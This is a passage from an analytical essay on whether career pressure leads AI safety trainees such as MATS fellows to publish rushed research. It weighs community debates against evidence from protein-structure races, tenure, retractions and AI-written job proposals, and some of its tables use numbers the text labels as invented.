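For his next cohort, Ngo chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole program without feeling much pressure to produce anything legible. This was probably the winter 2026 cohort, judging by the date of his comment. Neither he nor MATS appears to have published an account of how it went. MATS reported that all 87 fellows in that cohort contributed to the closing poster session, so Ngo's trainees presumably had to show something too. Six of the posters were about the theory of agency, but MATS's summary doesn't name the mentors. Ngo was selecting trainees again for summer 2026, according to *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations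 match actual rankings?*, an analysis of that round's applications. This at least suggests that he didn't consider the format a failure.

Even a full report would not show whether less pressure to publish leads to deeper work. Ngo changed whom he selected, while the rewards outside his group stayed the same. If his trainees did unusually deep work, that might be because they felt less pressure or because they were unusually good at this kind of research. They could also still be at a disadvantage later, when a laboratory asked what they had produced in twelve weeks. A better test would guarantee a year of funding to a random half of the trainees already in the program, then have experts judge everyone's work without knowing who had the guarantee.

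MATS staff have accepted part of this criticism. Before MATS began arranging extension funding itself, a critic on LessWrong parodied the thoughts of a trainee rushing from the extension application to the grant application to a list of fashionable topics, such as linear probes. In reply, MATS staff defended the program's mentorship but conceded that trainees ideally shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early. They proposed funding some trainees unconditionally for one or two years. The longer extension partly meets this aim. Sara Price, a trainee in the spring 2024 extension, told MATS that it might be the most valuable part of the program because it left more time to explore independently.

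### Whether filters keep weak work out

Kidd expected readers to object that rapid growth would lower the quality of the field. He said he didn't really understand this concern. He argued that grantmakers and programs like MATS could keep their standards high if many weak researchers arrived. Moderators could become stricter if weak posts crowded the forums, or the site could change how karma affects what readers see. Funders could slow growth as a last resort. He also expected a bigger field to achieve more in total even if the average researcher got worse.

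Moderation would help against confused or lazy posts, but much less against a clear, well-written post with a false result, because moderators don't rerun experiments. Later selection could catch such a post if the selector had time to examine it, but it is also one of the reasons people want something to show. After interviewing Kidd, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* told listeners that some tangible research output is "for practical purposes a requirement" for getting into MATS. That is the host's summary rather than a MATS rule, but applicants who heard it would have good reason to publish something.

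Kidd's sharpest critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, and has evaluated grants for the LTFF. Habryka argued that the people a filter is meant to exclude will learn what selectors look for and imitate it, which makes almost every way of judging talent less reliable. He compared this to a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer a middling price and owners of good cars stop selling. Among trainees, the equivalent would be that selectors see so many inflated posts that they discount all of them, so authors gain little from being careful.

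Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar in every program for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it. His reply doesn't quite address the worry that rejected applicants could read the posts of people who got in and write something similar, without needing to lobby MATS.

The two also disagreed about the facts. Habryka said that the quality of the median trainee had obviously fallen over the last few cohorts, and that by the end of a program half of trainees couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd thought the figure of half was wrong. He said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all consistently risen, though he had no charts ready. He also cited MATS's falling acceptance rate, but that fits both views, since Habryka worries that more people are trying to get in.

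Habryka took the mentor ratings most seriously and asked whether anyone had broken them down by mentor. He suspected the ratings had risen because newer mentors mainly wanted machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and that he considered it a strength. The average rating can therefore mislead when the mix of mentors changes.

| | Earlier cohort | Later cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from mentors who want strategic judgment | 6.0 | 5.8 |
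| Average rating from mentors who want technical skill | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Share of ratings from the technical group | 20% | 70% |
| Overall average | 6.4 | 7.2 |

Both groups of mentors have become slightly less impressed, but the overall average has risen by 0.8 because more of the ratings now come from the more generous group. MATS could settle this part of the dispute by publishing the ratings that the same mentors gave in different years.

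An alum of both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 programs gave a more moderate account. To this alum, the later cohort seemed slightly weaker, with fewer very impressive people but also fewer very incompetent ones. Most of the later cohort were seriously concerned about AI risk, though a few seemed never to have thought about it. The alum suggested that MATS state the danger of AI bluntly on its website, which might deter people who had heard that the program looks good on a CV for a PhD or a well-paid lab job.

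None of these people compared the soundness of trainees' posts. Habryka cares most, including when hiring, about whether researchers understand and care about the largest risks, and Kidd's evidence is mainly about technical ability. A trainee could be strong in both respects and still publish before running a control. The alum's comment is more relevant to the second link, because people who join to improve their CVs should respond more strongly to whatever selectors reward. Another commenter warned that filtering also takes money and skilled people's time, and that good candidates get lost when there are too many applications to read.

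Habryka expects applicants to game every signal, but he doesn't want less public writing. He thinks people who want to lead organizations should publish their ideas to develop and demonstrate good judgment, unless they can spend a long time with a mentor who has it.

### Publishing quickly for status

An earlier LessWrong commenter stated the worry about haste most directly. The commenter thought the forums lacked the established standards of machine learning, so trends and personalities could have too much influence on which research people admired. Because the field was growing fast, a researcher could gain a lot of status by publishing quickly and claiming a large contribution. The commenter expected this to encourage catchy new terms, impressive but uninformative mathematics, philosophical arguments with no experiments, and work designed to please insiders.

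The commenter based this prediction on incentives and gave no examples of posts that had gone wrong. The commenter also pointed to similar failures in published machine-learning papers, which the forums could be expected to repeat. If peer-reviewed papers have the same faults, the forum format may not be the main cause.

The commenter qualified this by adding that most people in the field believe making AI safe is the most important research problem there is, and wouldn't publish something only to advance their careers if it drew attention away from better ideas. That probably does deter cynical posts. But a trainee who sincerely believes her result matters for human survival has both an unselfish reason and a career reason to publish it this week, even if her experiment lacks a necessary control.

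Running experiments faster can make research more careful or less careful. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a trainee from the winter 2026 cohort recalled that the program "was a lot about learning to go fast". The trainee at first left experiments running overnight, then realized that 32 graphics processors could do in half an hour what 2 could do in eight hours. Both use 16 processor-hours, so they cost about the same. A researcher can use the time saved to chase a more striking number or to try five random seeds. If Ines's checks were slow mainly because she was waiting for the computer, more processors might let her finish them before the laboratory's deadline.

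### The case for posting early

Neel Nanda's career is the usual example of what early posting can do. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Nanda challenged himself to write one blog post a day for a month to overcome his perfectionism. According to the episode's introduction, the posts helped start the field of mechanistic interpretability and led him to meet his partner of four years. Nanda calls this maximizing his "luck surface area", meaning creating more opportunities for good things to happen by chance.

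The benefit to a perfectionist is plausible, because someone who never considers a project finished gets no feedback to learn from and may eventually give up. Nanda thinks doing things is a skill that improves with practice and that most people overestimate the risks. He has also posted unedited three-hour YouTube videos of himself reading papers, one of which has 30,000 views.

But the example comes from someone who benefited greatly from posting, and an organization that encourages people to enter the field published the interview. People who wrote thirty posts that nobody read are rarely interviewed about them. A daily deadline also suits opinions and explanations better than experiments, since Ines would be reporting her probe's 94% on the day she found it.

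Early posting is easiest to defend when the author wants criticism she can't get elsewhere. Ines, for example, wants it from anyone who has tried the same probe. Nanda also recommends asking language models for harsh feedback, for instance by telling the model that a friend wrote the draft and would be upset if the model held anything back. This is free and private, so Ines should probably do it before posting. The feedback might well raise the question of sentence length, but it is less likely to mention a researcher in another city who abandoned the same probe last month.

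Whether the field gains as much as the author depends on how often such results hold up. Suppose a second researcher reads Ines's March post and starts building on it instead of waiting nine weeks for the checks. The second researcher gains nine weeks if the result is sound, but wastes nine if it is flawed and nobody notices. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that readers catch 70% of flaws almost at once.

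| What happens | Effect on the second researcher | Chance if half of such results are sound | Chance if a fifth are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is sound | Gains 9 weeks | 50% | 20% |
| Result is flawed and a reader notices | Almost none | 35% | 56% |
| Result is flawed and nobody notices | Loses 9 weeks | 15% | 24% |
| Average | | Gains about 3 weeks | Loses about 0.4 weeks |

The fourth link therefore depends partly on the third. Sharing early results helps the second researcher if half of them are sound, but if only a fifth are, she would do better to wait, or to repeat the key experiment before building on it. Nobody in these debates estimated what share of the results in trainees' posts is sound.

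### Publish or perish

Another long-running argument concerns where alignment researchers should publish. In 2023, a machine learning academic wrote on LessWrong that he had urged researchers outside universities to write up their work properly for conferences. They told him that it was a lot of work, that they could just talk to each other, and that nobody had the time or wanted to do it. He concluded, perhaps half in jest, that funders should make funding conditional on legible outputs.

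This is almost the reverse of Ngo's complaint, but it concerns different people. Ngo thought trainees, who still need funding and colleagues, were under too much pressure to produce legible work, while the academic thought established groups, which already have both, were under too little. A rule that made an established researcher write one clear paper a year could make a trainee drop a difficult question in her third week.

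The academic also suggested that unpublished research protects its authors from competition, because newcomers have to talk to them, but admitted that this was a cynical view. Others found it far-fetched, since anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum. A simpler explanation is that people find formatting papers and answering reviewers tedious.

The fullest defense of forum writing came from a researcher who had written about neuroscience and alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed alignment paper. He thought far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same effort on journal articles. Some authors had told him he might be the first person outside their circle to read their paper in detail. He estimated that preparing work for a conference would cut some people's useful research by half or more. He also pointed out that academics distort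 their work to build a record, by exaggerating its originality, following fashions and splitting one result into several papers.

Another participant, who publishes in both places, replied that this researcher was unusually active in seeking out experts and that most people on the forums weren't. He wrote that it is very easy to believe one is making progress when reviewers would quickly show that the work repeats earlier studies or isn't properly thought through, and that his own thinking had to be clearer when he wrote for reviewers. His experience with both kinds of writing makes this some of the best testimony for the third link. But he was comparing forum posts with papers in general, and didn't attribute the weaker posts to job applications.

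He also thought that people early in their careers need a formal record more than established researchers do. Another commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who said they had never heard of the author or couldn't understand the claims well enough to call them wrong. A trainee who wants a job outside the community may therefore gain little from a forum post. Several people on both sides recommended putting a paper online without submitting it to a journal, though a confounded probe would then go unnoticed unless a reader looked for one.

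Academia and the AI safety community have since moved closer. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. A reader commenting on Transformer claimed, without giving evidence, that most MATS trainees publish at a main conference. If academic departments hire more people who work on safety, trainees have more reason to turn a preliminary post into a paper.

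### Whether incentives excuse the author

A widely shared essay about academic science, reposted on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, argues that researchers have a choice about doing weak work even when incentives favor it. Its author asks scientists how they know that doing the right thing would hurt their careers, and thinks many have simply accepted it as fact. Careers depend on so many things that cutting a corner might, in his illustration, raise a graduate student's chance of a faculty job from 7% to 11%, but almost certainly not from 3% to 80%. Most students will leave academia whatever they do, he says, so they may as well keep their integrity. He adds that waiting for a secure job before behaving better is a mistake, because the pressure doesn't fade with promotion.

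Part of this applies well to trainees. In the earlier example, Ines raised her chance from 0.40 to 0.46 by posting before the laboratory's decision, which is a small reward for putting her name on something that might be wrong. Selectors also publish so little about how they use posts that she can't know whether even that gain is real. The head of Redwood Research, who has had a secure position for years, wrote in the founders discussion that status and social pressure in the AI safety community distort his motivations and probably lead him to act worse.

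The argument about leaving the field anyway applies less well to alignment trainees. Kidd put the share of MATS alumni working on AI safety at about 80%, so a typical trainee can expect to stay. She therefore has more to lose if a careless post damages her reputation, but she also finds it harder to dismiss the idea that a post now could decide where she works next.

The essay is also aimed at people who know they are doing something questionable. If Ines hid that she hadn't tested for sentence length, she would be responsible, and the March deadline would explain her decision but not excuse it. Someone who posts in March and lists the missing checks has done nothing wrong, and neither has a trainee who has never heard of the control because the successful posts she learned from didn't include it. As in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, telling her to be honest would change nothing. In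 that case, the mentor who knows which controls are missing and the selector who decides whether to ask about them can do the most to improve matters.

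## Evidence from other sciences and labor markets

Measuring whether trainees do worse research under pressure requires an objective score for each result and some record of the pressure on its author. Structural biology comes close to having both. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure for quality.

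### Racing to solve proteins

A scientist who publishes a protein structure first gets more credit than one who publishes it second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked whether this leads scientists to deposit worse structures. They studied 20,434 structures, each the first released for its protein. Their quality index combines the level of detail in the experimental data, the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at implausible angles, and how well the model fits data that the scientist held back while building it.

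Hill and Stein couldn't observe how much competition each scientist expected, so they compared proteins by importance. They predicted each structure's citations from facts a scientist would know in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, and compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. Two teams were working on the same protein at once in about 10% of the more important cases and 6% of the less important ones. After collecting their data, scientists finished the more important structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. With a gap that large, a typical structure in the more important group would be worse than roughly three quarters of those in the less important group.

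The gap in quality could arise because important proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, since large proteins are usually harder. Size predicted quality well, but adjusting for it reduced the gap by only about 10%. They also compared structures from the same senior scientist, in case careless people prefer important proteins. A quality gap of about half a standard deviation remained, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear.

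The better test compares ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, which try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and care less about publishing first. If important proteins are harder to study, they should be harder for both, so any extra drop in quality at ordinary laboratories more likely comes from competition.

| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
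| Structures in the sample | 16,215 | 4,219 |
| Structures with a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Average time from data collection to deposit | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| Extra time spent on important proteins | About 2.5 months less | Nearly 2 months more |
| Quality of important proteins compared with others | About 0.65 standard deviations lower | About 0.26 standard deviations lower |

The difference between the two quality gaps is about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein treat as a conservative estimate of the effect of competition. It is conservative because the genomics groups may also compete a little. But those groups have larger teams and solve simpler proteins on average. If their methods help most with important proteins, the comparison would overstate the effect of competition.

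This is the best available evidence for the third link, that work done under pressure is less sound. Most of the ordinary laboratories' structures came with a journal paper, so peer review evidently didn't remove the gap, and preliminary posts get less checking than that. However, a coarse structure is imprecise rather than false, and the archive shows how coarse it is. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were too coarse for designing drugs, by one published standard, but many of those could still show what a protein does. Ines's headline, by contrast, is wrong if her probe only detects long sentences. The closest equivalent to a coarse structure would be a post that reports a result from one seed on one model and labels it as such.

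The table also suggests that sharing early doesn't have to lower quality. The genomics groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, and the structures were no worse. These groups often saved the time by not writing a paper, and their deposits are more like research notes than journal articles. Yet they shared first despite being under less competitive pressure. Posting in March may therefore do no harm to Ines's work if she skips only the formatting, but skipping the checks would harm it.

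### How much checking scientists would give up

The archive can't show which steps a hurried scientist skips, so Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine having preliminary results. They told some that a rival was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and told others that almost certainly no one was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17.

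The respondents also said which of six precautions they would take before submitting, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their code. The threat of a rival lowered the average score on this list by only 3.4%, though the drop was 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. Scientists apparently expected to save a third of the time while doing almost as much checking. They may have planned to work longer hours or put other projects aside, or they may have been reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip a replication.

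Only 309 of just over 3,000 structural biologists completed the survey. A wider version of it drew 8,237 responses from nearly 100,000 researchers in fields ranging from ecology to optics and social psychology, but not computer science. In almost every field, the threat of a rival reduced both the time researchers spent and the checks they did.

Working faster helps a trainee much less. Even if Ines cut her checks from nine weeks to six, the laboratory stops taking applications in two weeks, so she would have to leave something out or wait. A scientist with 17 months can work faster and still repeat the main experiment. Short programs could therefore cause a bigger loss of quality than Hill and Stein found, even if trainees are just as conscientious as biologists.

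Ines also faces a different kind of pressure from a biologist, because she fears missing a closing date rather than losing to a rival. Losing a race is often less serious than scientists expect. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish. A late applicant has no comparable fallback at a laboratory that has filled its one position.

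### What it costs to repair rushed work

Later scientists corrected much of the damage. When Hill and Stein replaced each first structure with the best version deposited since, about three quarters of the estimated loss from racing disappeared. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1. Each repeat also cost roughly as much as the original, because a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment.

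They put the price of a structure at about $120,000 and multiplied it by the number of repeats. Depending on the price and on what counts as a repeat, racing has cost the field between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts all 54,816 repeated structures, whether or not they improved on the first. The strictest definition counts only 18,963, and even that count assumes nobody would have repeated those structures if the first team had taken its time.

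This is a rare attempt to measure part of the fourth link, whether the loss exceeds the benefit of early sharing. Hill and Stein didn't put a value on having the first version sooner, so they measured only the loss. They also point out that rushed work does little harm if others can easily add to it. Their example is an ornithologist who surveyed egg proteins from more than 700 species. If he had rushed out a survey of 350, someone else could have added the rest without redoing his work.

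An alignment experiment is usually closer to the eggs than to the crystals. If Ines shares her code and data, another researcher can rerun the probe in an afternoon with a new seed, or with true and false sentences of matched length. A flawed post is therefore much easier to fix than a flawed structure, but there's no guarantee that anyone will fix it, particularly if the post has six karma and its author has moved on.

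Structural biologists once had a custom that reduced the pressure to publish first. A scientist who announced that she had grown crystals of a protein could generally expect others to let her solve its structure. A forum post could stake a similar claim in alignment. But the biologists' custom broke down as their field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Alignment is also growing quickly, so a similar custom there might not last.

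### Before and after tenure

The second link is whether people publish more when a career decision is coming, and protein races provide little evidence about it. American universities offer a useful comparison because professors usually spend several years on probation before the university decides whether to give them tenure, a permanent position. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 12,000 US faculty members in 15 disciplines.

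Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* describes a study of the five years before tenure and the five years after. Publication rates rose steeply during the probationary years and typically peaked the year before tenure. Despite the headline, the average rate afterwards settled near that peak. The work itself changed more, with tenured researchers producing more novel work but fewer highly cited papers.

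People's research also changes as they get older, so the timing could be a coincidence. To test this, *Tenure and research trajectories* compared people at the same career age who got tenure in different years, as well as research settings with and without tenure. The changes followed the year each person got tenure. This is good evidence that a career decision affects what people publish and when.

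A peak in publications before tenure doesn't show that the papers were poor. A new professor has to recruit students and set up a laboratory, so the resulting papers start to appear a few years later. She may also submit finished work promptly. Universities tend to give tenure to people who have recently been productive, which would produce some of the rise even if nobody responded to the deadline. The papers from before tenure were also more likely to become highly cited. Citations measure attention more than soundness, but this would be surprising if professors had been padding their records with weak papers.

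Tripodi and colleagues describe three things tenure might do: select productive people, push them to produce before the decision, or free them to take risks afterwards. If the push were the main effect, output should fall after tenure, but on average it stayed close to its peak. The increase in novel work fits better with tenure freeing people to take risks. It also fits Ngo's complaint that trainees avoid deep questions because their careers depend on legible projects. If he is right, career pressure may narrow what trainees study more than it makes their results wrong.

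A tenure candidate has years to finish a paper and get it through peer review, so she can publish more before the decision without publishing anything unfinished. That is much harder for someone in a twelve-week program. The extension also doesn't give trainees the freedom that tenure gives professors, because they need another job after 6 or 12 months. One therefore shouldn't expect them to start taking risks as soon as they get the extension.

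### Retractions and corrections

The strongest evidence against the worry comes from *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015). Many people believe that pressure to publish makes scientists dishonest, but much of the earlier evidence relied on what scientists said about themselves. The paper instead tested which risk factors predicted whether a publication would later be retracted or corrected. Retractions are usually for misconduct, whereas corrections are normally honest repairs of minor mistakes.

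Fanelli and colleagues found that productive scientists and those in countries with high pressure to publish had fewer retractions and were more likely to correct their papers. If pressure caused misconduct, these groups should have had more retractions. The researchers concluded that the evidence largely contradicted the idea that pressure to publish is a major cause of misconduct.

*Misconduct policies, academic culture and career stage affect scientific integrity* (The Publication Plan, 2015) reports that they also found misconduct more likely early in a career and in countries that pay scientists cash for individual publications, which is less comforting for trainees. A job that depends on a post resembles a cash bonus for a paper more than it resembles the general pressure in a national university system. Misconduct was also more likely where people found it hard to criticize one another.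 That should favor LessWrong, where a stranger can question a result in the comments an hour after it appears.

Retractions are a poor measure of haste, though. If Ines published her 94% figure and disclosed that she hadn't tested for sentence length, that wouldn't be misconduct, and no journal would retract the paper for it. The study is evidence against the claim that pressure makes people cheat. It is much weaker evidence on whether pressure makes honest people check less, which is all the third link requires. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, research gets worse even though nobody cheats.

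Retractions also depend on someone finding the problem and a journal acting on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of papers in a high-pressure country are seriously flawed and journals retract 1 in 200 of those, while in a second country 6% are flawed and journals retract 1 in 100. Per 10,000 papers, the first country has 1,000 flawed papers and 5 retractions, and the second has 600 flawed papers and 6 retractions. Prominent scientists' papers probably get more scrutiny, which would make their low retraction rate more impressive than it looks.

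The result on corrections suggests that a study of trainees' posts shouldn't count each corrected post as a failure. If Ines learns in April that her probe measures sentence length and adds a note to her post, she has done what a good researcher should, but her record would look worse than that of a trainee who never looks at her post again. To find out how many posts were sound, someone would have to rerun the experiments in a random sample of posts, corrected or not.

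### When AI made applications cheap

The first link, about selectors, is hard to test because laboratories don't publish data on whom they reject. But Freelancer.com, a website where people hire freelancers for small digital jobs, gave researchers its records. Galdin and Silbert used them in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) to study 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the website added its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

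Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it responded to the job. They also recorded how long each applicant took to apply after opening the job. Employers could see the proposal but not this time. Before ChatGPT, the same person wrote better-tailored proposals when she spent longer on them, and applicants who spent longer were more likely to do the job well.

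| | Before ChatGPT | After March 26, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade for a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much to an applicant as a much better proposal (one standard deviation) | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in a hired worker's chance of a five-star result, per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | About zero |

Proposals from the website's own tool averaged a grade of 11.9, which few people had reached by hand. Among these, the ones that took longer had lower grades. Time spent on an application still predicted good work about as well as before, but it no longer showed in the text. Employers reacted fairly quickly, and by some point after April 2023 a better proposal helped an applicant much less than it once had, though it still helped somewhat.

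The average job also attracted more applications, with 29 before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers seriously considered about 12 of them before and 17 after, which is a smaller share. Easier writing can't explain all of the growth in applications, because the number of workers on the website also rose. But one would fear the same pattern in alignment if trainees could produce posts with little effort.

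Galdin and Silbert observed all of this. They also built a model like Spence's, fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT, and simulated the market without written proposals as a signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Employers ended up no worse off, because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

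Nobody has observed those changes in hiring. Galdin and Silbert inferred each worker's ability from her price and the time she spent applying, and the real proposals kept some of their value. The size of the effect also depends on price, because better workers on the website tended to charge more and, without a way to show their ability, lost jobs to cheaper applicants. Trainees don't compete on price for a place at MATS or a job at Anthropic, so the 19% figure doesn't apply to them.

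The observed results support part of the first link. Employers rewarded writing when it was a useful indicator of an applicant's quality, and rewarded it less when it no longer was. They could learn how useful it was from thousands of finished jobs with star ratings. A laboratory that hires five researchers a year has much less evidence to learn from, and may keep rewarding polished posts long after they have stopped being a useful indicator.

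A forum post takes far more work than a proposal on Freelancer.com, where applicants spent an average of a minute and a half on about 89 words. Ines needed more than six weeks to get her result, and a language model that wrote her post in seconds would save her only the last few days. If a model also ran the experiments, the gap would be much smaller. But her checks would also take less work, so a selector could reasonably expect to see them.

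Employers on the website also knew very little else about applicants. Reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated. A weaker written signal should hurt a trainee less if her mentor can vouch for her. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers use tests that AI can't game, or hire people briefly to see how they work, as in the four-week trials that some alignment managers want.
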